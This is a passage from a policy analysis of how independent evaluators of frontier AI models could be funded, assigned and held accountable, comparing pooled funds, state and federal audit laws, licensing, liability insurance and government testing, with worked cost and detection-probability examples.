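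Bidding may also take too long before a release. If the committee needs five weeks to compare plans and the developer supplies a near-final model three weeks before launch, the committee has to start before the model is ready. The administrator could save time by checking evaluators' skills, security and conflicts in advance and agreeing on standard plans for routine tests. It would then need only to draw a name when a developer gave notice. Full bidding would suit longer investigations that don't have to finish before a launch.

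### Who receives the results

The AI Assessment Fund plan does not specify who would receive an evaluator's findings. Kalkar and colleagues propose sending the full report to the company and the designation body, and to a regulator or court if the company had to correct something. If a test also involved a business that uses the model, that business would learn what was relevant to its own system but not the developer's secrets. Standards bodies and policymakers would get anonymized findings combined from many evaluations.

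The public would get a short statement of the evaluation's scope, overall result and limits. Readers could see what the evaluator did not examine, but they couldn't check the reasoning behind the result. Charnock and colleagues want much more detailed public reports from embedded evaluators. Because an evaluator's independence from the company doesn't guarantee good work, a pool could adopt this stronger rule and publish each full report with narrow redactions.

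A company that disagreed with a finding could give its reasons, and a panel of other licensed evaluators would review substantive disputes. Any unresolved disagreement would stay on the record.

### Five budget accounts and a reserve for repeat tests

Kalkar and colleagues divide their fund into five accounts, without suggesting how much should go into each:

- **Core verification** pays for the planned evaluations.
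- **The protected reserve** pays for repeat tests, responses to incidents and new tests after a company has fixed a fault.
- **Shared methods and new entrants** provides temporary grants for training, reusable methods and tests of evaluators' own skills.
- **Public reporting** pays for compiling and publishing the combined findings.
- **Administration and oversight** covers assignments, security, financial audits and appeals.

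The reserve is the most important safeguard in the budget. Without it, the administrator would have to cancel a planned evaluation whenever it wanted to check a doubtful result. The administrator could draw on the reserve when documented evidence met set conditions, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto the work. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority already has a similar power to require an expert review of a financial firm at the firm's expense.

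The grants for shared methods are more controversial, because industry money would help shape how evaluators test the industry. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* proposes that only non-industry money fund specifications of what "safe" and "tested" mean. Companies would instead pay for shared testing infrastructure, perhaps through the engineering body MLCommons.

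This division is sensible but can be hard to apply. For example, software for running a test might limit a model to ten attempts, which affects the score. A pool could still follow the principle on the most important question by letting a publicly funded body set the threshold for calling a model dangerous.

### Access stays with the developer

Adan and colleagues note that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form. A pooled fund does not change that, so a developer that disliked its assigned evaluator could still supply the model late or with its safeguards on.

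Kalkar and colleagues propose a procedure for such disputes. The evaluator's plan would list the access it needed, and the designation body would judge whether the request was proportionate. The developer could object and offer an alternative. If the two sides still disagreed, an arbitration authority would make a final, legally binding decision. An evaluator that didn't get what it needed could report "insufficient evidence", so a developer couldn't pass by withholding information. This works only if regulators and customers treat that result as a reason not to rely on the model.

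Sometimes the organisation under examination can't supply the evidence. Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside company, FAST Enterprises, for data about its automated system. When the state's auditor general asked for data, the agency failed to provide credible, complete and timely records, which impeded later audits. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want developers to be required to share information with evaluators of products that other businesses build on their models.

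Koivula and Tlaie offer evaluators less protection. They suggest secure computing environments, a protected channel for reporting interference, and sanctions for companies that retaliate. But expulsion may be the most severe penalty a voluntary fund can impose, and a company that has just obstructed an evaluator might want to leave anyway.

An evaluator may also want access that the pool doesn't provide, such as a place inside the company, which would give it a reason to please the developer. The administrator could reduce this problem by requiring evaluators to disclose any talks with a developer about such access, and by excluding them from the draw for that developer while the talks continue.

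### The AI Safety Fund

The closest existing arrangement is the AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched in October 2023 with charitable donors. OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023) puts the initial commitment at over $10 million but does not break it down by donor. The charitable donors were Eric Schmidt, Jaan Tallinn, and the McGovern and Packard foundations, though the Packard Foundation had not yet formally committed its money. Schmidt and Tallinn had invested in Anthropic, so some of the charitable money came from people with a stake in a developer.

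The Meridian Institute, an outside organization, was the fund's first administrator. It was supported by an advisory committee of independent experts, AI company employees and experienced grant-makers. The announcement did not specify how many seats the companies would have or whether the committee could block a grant. Meridian Institute's *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023) adds that Meridian would draw on the member companies' technical and operational expertise.

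In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the Forum has managed the fund directly since then. The four company donors' money is therefore now managed by an industry body they founded. There is no sign that the Forum has misused this position, but other pools should name an independent successor in case their administrator closes.

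The AI Safety Fund's first grants, in 2024, went to researchers it had invited to develop new ways of evaluating frontier models, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. The second round was an open competition. The fund's *RFP* (2024), a call for cybersecurity projects, offered $350,000 to $600,000 for research lasting up to a year. It described the fund as independent of its funders and promised that applicants would not be disqualified for holding critical views of them. Applicants had to satisfy a conflict-of-interest policy.

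The Frontier Model Forum chose the 11 second-round projects from over 100 proposals. For example, researchers at Morgan State University are comparing how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI tools, and Nemesys Insights is running a human uplift study and building a benchmark on industrial control systems. The Forum will spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent obstacles in safety and security research.

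| | AI Assessment Fund | Kalkar and colleagues' fund | AI Safety Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Proposal | Proposal | Operating since 2023 |
| Source of money | Voluntary fee of 0.05% of AI capital spending, plus charities | Compulsory fee based on workload and size | Donations from companies and charities |
| Administrator | Independent non-profit | Separate body that companies and evaluators cannot govern | Frontier Model Forum |
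| What it pays for | Assessments of companies' models | Evaluations by licensed IVOs, repeat tests and shared methods | Research on models already in use |
| Who picks the evaluator of a developer's model | The fund | The administrator, through a committee | Outside its remit |

As far as its public terms show, the AI Safety Fund gives developers no direct say over its grantees' findings. Developers influence the fund mainly through the choice of subjects, the advisory committee and the Forum's management. Because the fund covers only deployed models, grantees may be able to use ordinary customer access instead of asking developers for special access. But this restriction also excludes testing before a release, when a bad result could still stop or delay the launch.

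The AI Safety Fund also does not end its grantees' other ties to developers. Apollo Research, SecureBio and Faculty all received second-round grants and have also worked directly with OpenAI or Anthropic. The grants, which averaged around $450,000 across 11 recipients, are too small to replace that work. Under Koivula and Tlaie's formula, one large company would contribute about as much in a year as the fund raised at its launch, or several times more.

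The second round also shows that ordinary grant-making is too slow to fund testing before a release. Cybersecurity proposals were due on 20 January 2025, and the Forum announced the 11 grantees on 11 December. That pace is normal for research, but a developer might release several models in the meantime.

### What older funds separate, and what they leave dependent

Compulsory fees provide most of the money for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the firms that audit American public companies. America's securities regulator, the SEC (2026), approved $306.0 million in fees for 2026. Public companies pay $280.3 million of this, and brokers and dealers pay the rest. A company that dislikes the PCAOB would face legal action if it stopped paying.

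The PCAOB's fee pays for oversight of auditors, but companies still choose and pay for their own audits. If AI developers paid a similar fee, the evaluators' regulator would have a steady income, but each developer could still hire its own evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues copy the PCAOB's way of collecting money and add central assignment of evaluators.

The PCAOB also depends on the SEC for its budget. The 2026 fee was 18.4% lower than the year before, and the budget fell 9.4% to $362.1 million. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said the fee functions like a tax and stressed avoiding excessive burdens on business. The cuts may have removed waste, and they included large reductions in board members' pay. Still, a government could weaken AI evaluations by cutting the pool's fee, without changing any evaluator's findings. A law could guard against this by setting a minimum budget several years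 in advance.

The Health Effects Institute, funded by the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor vehicle industry, studies how air pollution affects health. Its Research Committee and Review Committee assess projects independently of the sponsors and of each other. An AI fund could likewise have one group commission an evaluation and another judge its quality, so that nobody judging the work would have to admit that they had chosen the wrong evaluator.

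The institute still needs both sponsors to keep paying. Its position is also easier than an AI evaluator's in one respect, because air pollution research doesn't usually determine whether a particular company can go ahead with an imminent product launch.

Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' content, gets its money from an irrevocable trust. Meta initially put in $130 million to cover six years. A separate legal entity holds the board members' contracts, and trustees must agree before anyone can end one. Meta therefore can't dismiss a board member or withhold that year's money in response to an unwelcome decision.

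But the trust relies on Meta to top it up, so the board's long-term survival depends on the company it judges. A trust for AI evaluations would work best in its early years. As the money ran down, evaluators might start to wonder which reports would make another contribution more likely.

### A $30 million pool

Suppose three developers pay $30 million a year into a pool. Developer A pays 50% ($15 million), B pays 30% ($9 million) and C pays 20% ($6 million). Each developer releases four models a year, and an evaluation costs $1.5 million. The administrator sets aside a fifth of the money for repeat tests and divides the rest among the other four accounts. These figures are illustrative.

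| Account | With all three developers | After A leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Core verification | $18 million (12 evaluations) | $7.5 million (5 evaluations) |
| Protected reserve | $6 million (4 repeat tests) | $3 million (2 repeat tests) |
| Shared methods and new entrants | $3 million | $1.5 million |
| Public reporting | $1 million | $1 million |
| Administration and oversight | $2 million | $2 million |
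| **Total** | **$30 million** | **$15 million** |

Developer A tells the administrator in confidence that a new model will be ready for a hacking test in eight weeks. Of the six qualified evaluators, one sells A a monitoring product and another is partly owned by Developer C, so the administrator excludes both and draws one of the other four by lot. If A prefers one of the four, it has a 25% chance of getting that evaluator.

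A must not be able to reject evaluators without a good reason. If it could turn down two draws for any reason, its chance of getting its favourite would rise to 75%, because it would have up to three draws. A short list of evaluators also raises that chance. If only two are available, A has a 50% chance of getting its favourite, and if only one is available, the lottery makes no difference.

After the reports arrive, the administrator picks four of the year's 12 evaluations at random and pays a second evaluator to repeat each one. No evaluator knows in advance whether someone will check its work. The developer has to keep the tested version available, because a different result on a later version would be weak evidence that the first report was wrong. If repeat tests expose half of the softened reports they check, an evaluator that softens a report has about a 17% chance of being caught.

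That is below the 22.5% at which softening stopped being profitable in the earlier calculation. But here the administrator assigns the next evaluation, so the evaluator loses nothing by displeasing a developer unless the evaluator also wants work or access outside the pool.

The administrator may not want to choose every repeat test at random, because surprising results deserve to be checked. The reserve also has to pay for investigating incidents, and one $3 million investigation would use half of it, leaving enough for only two repeat tests.

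### If the largest payer leaves

If the pool is voluntary, A can leave. It now pays $15 million a year, but hiring evaluators for its four models directly would cost $6 million. Leaving would save it $9 million and let it choose its evaluators again.

The pool would lose half its money, although B and C would still account for two-thirds of its work. If administration and reporting cost the same as before and the administrator halved the grants for shared methods, the pool could afford only five of the eight evaluations B and C need. To pay for all eight and keep a fifth of its money in reserve, it would need about $20.6 million. If B and C split this in the same proportions as before, B's fee would rise from $9 million to $12.4 million and C's from $6 million to $8.3 million. Both would then pay more than the $6 million it would cost to hire evaluators directly, so they might leave too.

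A developer may influence the pool just by being able to leave it. An administrator that gets half its income from one developer might hesitate to order a repeat test of that developer's model, even if nobody there has complained. The pool's rules should therefore set the conditions for repeat tests in advance and give the administrator little discretion.

Charging by workload would make leaving less attractive to A, the largest developer. Each developer accounts for a third of the evaluations, so each would pay $10 million, and A would save $4 million by leaving, rather than $9 million. But the fee for C, the smallest developer, would rise from $6 million to $10 million, which could drive C out instead.

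The developers could also commit money for several years, as Meta did with its trust. If all three paid for three years in advance, the pool would start with $90 million. If A withdrew after the first year, the remaining $60 million would fully fund the pool for two more years, and the administrator could keep setting aside money to test A's models if A still provided access. This would give the others time to recruit new members or press for a law, but A could decline to pay again after the three years.

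Koivula and Tlaie's historical model is an association that more than 20 entrepreneurs founded after a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865. It later became the first TÜV, now a group of safety inspection organisations. Members had another reason to stay because the association insured boilers as well as inspecting them, so an owner who left presumably had to find other insurance. The AI Assessment Fund would pay only for inspections, which A could easily buy elsewhere.

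## Legal audit duties and liability insurance

A law could stop developers from leaving a pooled fund by requiring all of them to pay into it. None of the main American laws and bills does this. Some require developers to undergo an audit and others set standards for auditors, but all let the developer hire the auditor.

### What was in force in December 2026

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the act made Illinois the first state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers. The requirement applies to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

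California's governor signed two laws on 9 September 2026. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating IVOs, but doesn't require any developer to use one. The second creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell "covered" AI audits, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 defines a covered audit as a check on the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. If AB 1405 uses the same definition, an unregistered group could still test whether a model helps people make weapons.

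Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit" and that California's laws were a first step towards audit requirements. Her 2027 date may be early for California and Illinois, where the main deadlines are all in 2028 or later.

Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) announced the proposed federal law on 23 July, and it went to House committees the same day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Kalkar and colleagues still listed it as a proposal in November. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. If a later Congress revives it, it could replace the Illinois audits because, according to BillTrack50, it would override state laws on auditing frontier developers.

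The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" (Appendix 3.5 of the safety chapter, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues). This is closer to a safety test than the Illinois audit is, because the evaluators have to examine the model itself. But the developer still has to arrange for the evaluators to do the work.

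The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, and its provision for independent evaluation doesn't specify who would choose the evaluators, pay them or read their reports. A company that signed it could satisfy the wording by using either a respected outside evaluator or one friendly to the company.

### Who hires the auditor

The American laws and the federal bill give fuller answers. The FRONTIER Act has two rows because it would create two separate duties.

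| Rule | Who picks | Who pays | Test of independence | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer, every year | Developer; pay can't depend on the result | Neither side has a financial interest in the other | Developer first; the public and the state get a redacted report |
| California SB 813 | Whoever wants an assessment | The assessed company may pay, at market rates; pay can't depend on the result | No operational or management dependence; free from the company's control in reaching conclusions | No rule on individual findings; IVOs report their methods and funding changes to the state |
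| California AB 1405 | Whoever buys the audit | Whoever buys the audit | No interest likely to impair objectivity; no job talks with the company during the audit | The audited company |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Developer | Developer; pay can't depend on the result | Neither side has a financial interest in the other | Developer first; the public gets a redacted report |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment | Developer, from licensed IVOs | Typically the developer | IVO must show independence from the AI industry; regulations would add detail | Developer and the Commerce Department at the same time |

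Every rule that mentions audit results bans making an auditor's pay depend on them, but none stops a developer from replacing an auditor it found too strict. In Illinois, a developer must "annually retain" an auditor, so it can replace a strict one each year. Auditors therefore still have to compete for the work, even though the law guarantees that developers will pay for audits.

Gujarat's old system also combined a legal duty with auditors whom the factories chose and paid, and false reports were common. The Illinois act improves on that system by requiring auditors to describe their methods and sign their reports, and by letting the public read a redacted version. But its auditors have the same financial incentive to please their clients.

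The Illinois act's definition of independence also leaves a large gap. It would presumably disqualify an auditor that owned shares in the developer, but one that got 80% of its income from the developer's fees might still qualify, because the act permits payment and doesn't define "financial interest". The act also has no specific rules on selling advice, rotating staff or hiring former auditors. It does require audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which might supply some of those rules if auditors and courts read the phrase broadly.

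In 2025 the California Assembly described committee amendments to AB 1405 that would further restrict movement between auditors and the companies they audit. CalMatters' record of the bill shows that an earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final summary contains only the ban on seeking, negotiating or accepting such a job during the audit. An auditor could therefore apply for a job with the company as soon as the audit ended, unless the broader rule about impaired objectivity prevented it.

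Illinois could make developers pay for audits without letting them choose the auditors, and it wouldn't need a new tax to do so. The act already makes large developers share the cost of administering it. The state could choose the auditors and recover their fees in the same way. If six developers needed audits costing $12 million in total, each would pay $2 million on average, but none could threaten to hire a different auditor next year. This would be a small version of the compulsory pooled fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose.

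### What the audit checks and who can read it

A developer can pass the Illinois audit with a weak safety plan. The auditor checks whether the company has published a plan that covers the required subjects, whether it follows that plan, and how good its internal controls are. Suppose a company promises in its plan to test each new model's hacking ability for two days. If it does so, it has complied, even if a proper test would take two weeks. The auditor can recommend improvements to the company's compliance process, but the act doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the models are safe enough.

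The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would keep a compliance audit of this kind for large developers. The very largest, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to retain an IVO to judge whether their plans and safeguards are adequate. The Act defines adequate as ensuring that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Judging adequacy is much more useful than checking compliance, but it leaves the IVO far more discretion, so a conflict of interest could do more damage. An auditor can check whether a two-day test took place, but honest experts could disagree widely about whether a model's medical benefits outweigh a small chance of a pandemic.

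The advocacy group Fathom, which promotes IVOs, draws the same distinction. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner article by a Fathom staff member, compares an IVO's work to an "independent crash test" and contrasts it with an audit of whether a company kept its word. Unlike a crash tester, who can buy a car from a dealer, an IVO needs the developer's cooperation to examine an unreleased model.

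In Illinois, the developer must publish a redacted version of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It may remove material to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and it must describe and justify each removal as far as those concerns allow. The state receives the redacted version and has no express right to the full one, so it is hard for officials to find out whether a developer has removed unfavorable findings by calling them trade secrets.

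The FRONTIER Act has a better rule for IVO reports, because the IVO would submit them to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer might still see a draft first, so regulations should require the IVO to record any changes it makes afterward. The bill is less clear about compliance audits. One clause would send the Commerce Department a redacted report, while another would require an unredacted copy of anything a developer publishes with redactions. Congress should clarify that the department gets the full text.

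The developer would also have to give an IVO timely access to records, staff and systems, and the IVO would have to report any material limits on its access. METR and other evaluators now rely on developers' goodwill for access, so a legal right to it would be a considerable improvement.

### Licences, inspections and fines

An auditor that softens a report can lose its licence. In the earlier calculation, an evaluator avoided an expected loss of $450,000 by softening a report and lost $2 million if caught. If it also lost a licence worth $4 million in future work, being caught would cost it $6 million. Softening would then stop being profitable at a 7.5% chance of detection instead of 22.5%.

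The licence has much less effect if nobody inspects the work. Suppose a regulator re-examines one audit in ten and detects the softening in half of the softened reports it checks. An auditor who softens a report would then have a 5% chance of being caught, and the expected penalty would be only $300,000. Re-examining one audit in five would double the expected penalty to $600,000, enough to outweigh the gain.

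| Share of audits re-examined | Chance of catching a softened report | Expected penalty without a licence to lose | Expected penalty with a licence to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | $0 | $0 |
| One in ten | 5% | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| One in five | 10% | $200,000 | $600,000 |

The Illinois act does not provide for licensing or inspecting auditors. AB 1405 lets members of the public report misconduct by a registered auditor, and lets the state investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. But the public will rarely know that an auditor ignored a problem in a developer's private records. The auditor's employees are more likely to know, so the law's ban on retaliating against whistleblowers may matter more than the complaints system.

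Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to apply. This exception is well designed because it gives IVOs a commercial reason to report bad news.

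The rule could also encourage an IVO to list 200 possible weaknesses so that it could later claim to have warned about any of them, which would make it hard to find the five that mattered. The department could discourage this by requiring a ranking of the most serious problems. If there were only two or three IVOs, the department might also hesitate to revoke a licence, because developers would need the remaining ones to meet their legal duties.

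There may not be enough auditors. Didech, a lawmaker who defended the audit requirement in Illinois, told Rewind 93.5 that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work. Accounting firms know how to examine internal controls, but the Illinois act requires auditors to have access to people who know how to test a frontier model, and there are few of them. The station also reports that later amendments clarified auditors' qualifications in response to concerns from Anthropic and others. Consulting developers was reasonable because they understand the work, but they shouldn't decide who is qualified to audit them.

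Fines mostly fall on developers. A large fine should make developers get audited, but it gives them no reason to choose a strict auditor. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, such as failing to arrange an audit, and up to $3 million for later ones. For a company at the act's revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The act has no penalty for an auditor that issues a false report, and private citizens can't sue under it. The FRONTIER Act's fines for breaking its audit and reporting rules would be up to $1 million per violation per day, so a company that skipped its audit for 30 days could owe $30 million.

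### The case for private verifiers

Many IVO proposals rest on the theory of regulatory markets developed by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. As AI Frontiers summarises it, the government would decide what level of safety developers must achieve and license private regulators to supervise them. Developers would have to buy this supervision, and the government would hold the private regulators accountable for the results. Dean Ball has argued for a related version, which he compares to bank supervision, and Fathom turned it into model legislation.

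The main argument for this system is that legislators know less about AI than the companies they regulate, and a detailed law can be out of date within a year. A private regulator could change its tests when models change, without waiting for new legislation. Several private regulators could also try different methods, and the government could learn which methods find the most problems. A single public agency might keep using a poor test for years because nobody offered an alternative.

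Competition is also a weakness, because private regulators would compete for developers' business, and developers want supervision that is quick, cheap and lenient as well as good. Hadfield proposes that government hold the regulators accountable, which could work if officials can measure safety independently. That is feasible for frequent harms, such as faulty medical advice, because bad regulators would soon have visibly bad results. But a private regulator that was lax about engineered pandemics might have no visible failures until a pandemic occurred.

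Connecticut's 2026 law allows a pilot with up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs), according to Kalkar and colleagues. Certification would help a company defend itself in court without giving it full immunity. California's SB 813 now offers weaker protection, making an audit that follows a recognised standard relevant in a lawsuit over harm but not decisive. These legal benefits could persuade companies to volunteer, but they also give companies a reason to choose an IVO that is likely to certify them.

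In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Fathom argues that verification should be compulsory for cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, loss of control and self-improving AI, and voluntary for ordinary harms to people and property. It thinks a competitive market suits the voluntary part better. This is a significant concession from the verification model's main advocate, because the market is supposed to provide discipline, and frontier evaluations mostly concern catastrophic risks, which fall in the compulsory part.

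### Insurers with their own money at risk

A hired verifier that wrongly approves a dangerous model can still keep its fee. The essay in AI Frontiers proposes correcting this incentive by requiring developers to buy liability insurance, which pays people the developer harms. The insurer would then have its own capital at stake when it judged the developer's safety, because it might have to pay for the damage if it made the same mistake.

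For example, an insurer might charge $8 million a year to cover losses of up to $500 million. If the chance of a full loss is 1% a year, it would pay out $5 million a year on average and keep $3 million before its own costs. If it has been too lenient and the chance is really 3%, the average payout is $15 million and it loses $7 million a year. An auditor with a fixed fee would earn the same whether the risk was 1% or 3%.

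Insurance can also reward gradual improvement. If better monitoring reduced the risk from 3% to 1%, the insurer's expected payout would fall by $10 million a year, and the insurer could lower the developer's premium by part of that amount. A pass-or-fail audit gives a developer much less reason to improve once it has passed.

The developer would probably still choose its insurer and could look for the one with the mildest view of its risks. But that insurer could lose its own money if it underestimated them. Any evaluators it hired would therefore have a client that wanted an accurate answer, much like the investors who paid for one of the credit ratings in Strobl and Xia's comparison. This is the strongest reason to involve insurers, even if someone else has to deal with catastrophes.

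### Where insurance fails

Rare disasters undermine this argument. If the chance of a major loss is 1% a year, an insurer has about a 90% chance of going ten years without paying for one. A lax insurer could undercut careful rivals for a decade, pay its managers bonuses and look like the better business. Rules on how much capital insurers must hold would help, but to set them, an insurance regulator would have to estimate the risk that the insurers were supposed to estimate.

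Claims data won't settle the matter for a long time. If five developers operated for ten years without a catastrophic loss, those 50 company-years would still be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with an annual risk of nearly 6% per company. The early years would also be a poor guide to later ones, because the models would have changed so much.

Policies also have limits. An insurer with a $500 million limit would pay 1% of a $50 billion disaster. It would have a good reason to prevent the disaster, but no financial reason to care whether the damage was $1 billion or $50 billion. The Illinois act counts property damage as catastrophic only above $1 billion, twice this policy's limit. A government could require higher limits, but insurers might then refuse to sell the policy, and compulsory insurance would stop developers from operating. Governments could cover losses above a certain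 amount, though this would weaken the incentive that made insurance attractive.

An insurer also cares only about losses it would have to pay. If a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital and a court holds that the developer isn't liable, the insurer pays nothing. Compulsory insurance therefore needs clear liability rules, and American courts have had few cases involving AI catastrophes from which to develop them.

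Insurers already find ordinary AI risks hard to price. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers can't see which models their customers run, how the customers control them, or whether the claimed safeguards exist. They therefore can't tell careful customers from careless ones. CSIS discusses businesses that use AI, but an insurer covering a frontier developer would have the same problem with more complicated systems. It would need access to models, staff and incident records, just as an evaluator does.

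According to CSIS, cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never found a good way to verify customers' security. Many insurers now avoid covering AI risks instead of pricing them. Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief* reports that standard forms for excluding AI from policies took effect in January 2026. Google has arranged AI cover with Beazley, Chubb and Munich Re, but the magazine describes such deals as exceptions. It also quotes an argument that compulsory audits would give insurers the information they lack. If so, good audits have to be developed before good insurance, without waiting for insurers to create them.

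Insurers could still encourage audits before any law requires insurance. Miles Brundage told Fortune (2026) that insurers, investors and business customers might all demand audits. The AI Underwriting Company helps fund his non-profit, AVERI, and could benefit if insurance and audits develop together. The argument may be right, but insurers, like auditors, have a commercial interest in expanding the market.

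The other weakness is secrecy. An insurer that finds a fault may want it fixed but not made public, because victims' lawyers could use a published report in a claim the insurer would have to pay. A law that requires insurance would therefore also need to require disclosure of serious findings, at least to the government.

### Testing by government bodies

Government testing reduces evaluators' financial dependence on the developer more than the other options do. The developer doesn't employ civil servants and can't give next year's contract to a more agreeable evaluator. Charnock and colleagues point out that on-site government inspection already has a legal basis in meat production, banking and nuclear power. A similar law for AI could let inspectors test an unreleased model without the company's permission, which the UK AI Security Institute still needs.

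An opinion article in Fortune (2026) supports the FRONTIER Act by noting that drug companies don't have the final say on whether their trial results are good enough. The comparison supports public testing better than it supports IVOs, because drug companies can't choose their regulator, while the Act would let an AI developer choose among licensed IVOs. The government would mainly set rules, oversee IVOs and, according to BillTrack50, issue emergency orders against models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk.

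Government testers also have conflicts of interest. Ministers may want domestic AI companies to beat foreign ones, and security agencies may want to use a model they are supposed to test. A new administration could also cut the budget or replace the people in charge. Governments struggle to match AI companies' salaries, so their best testers may leave for jobs at the developers, as private evaluators do. Secrecy can also be worse, because an agency can easily justify classifying embarrassing results.

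A government can do some of the testing itself and leave the rest to IVOs. Kalkar and colleagues cite a survey whose respondents rated IVOs combined with other mechanisms at least as highly as IVOs alone for catching real harms, though this is only opinion. Even a modest public team could probably deter IVOs from softening their reports. If six very large developers each received two IVO reports a year, government testers could repeat the tests behind three of the 12, chosen at random. If they caught half of the softened reports they checked, an IVO that softened one would have a 12.5% chance of being caught. That is above the 7.5% at which softening stops being profitable for an IVO that could lose its licence.
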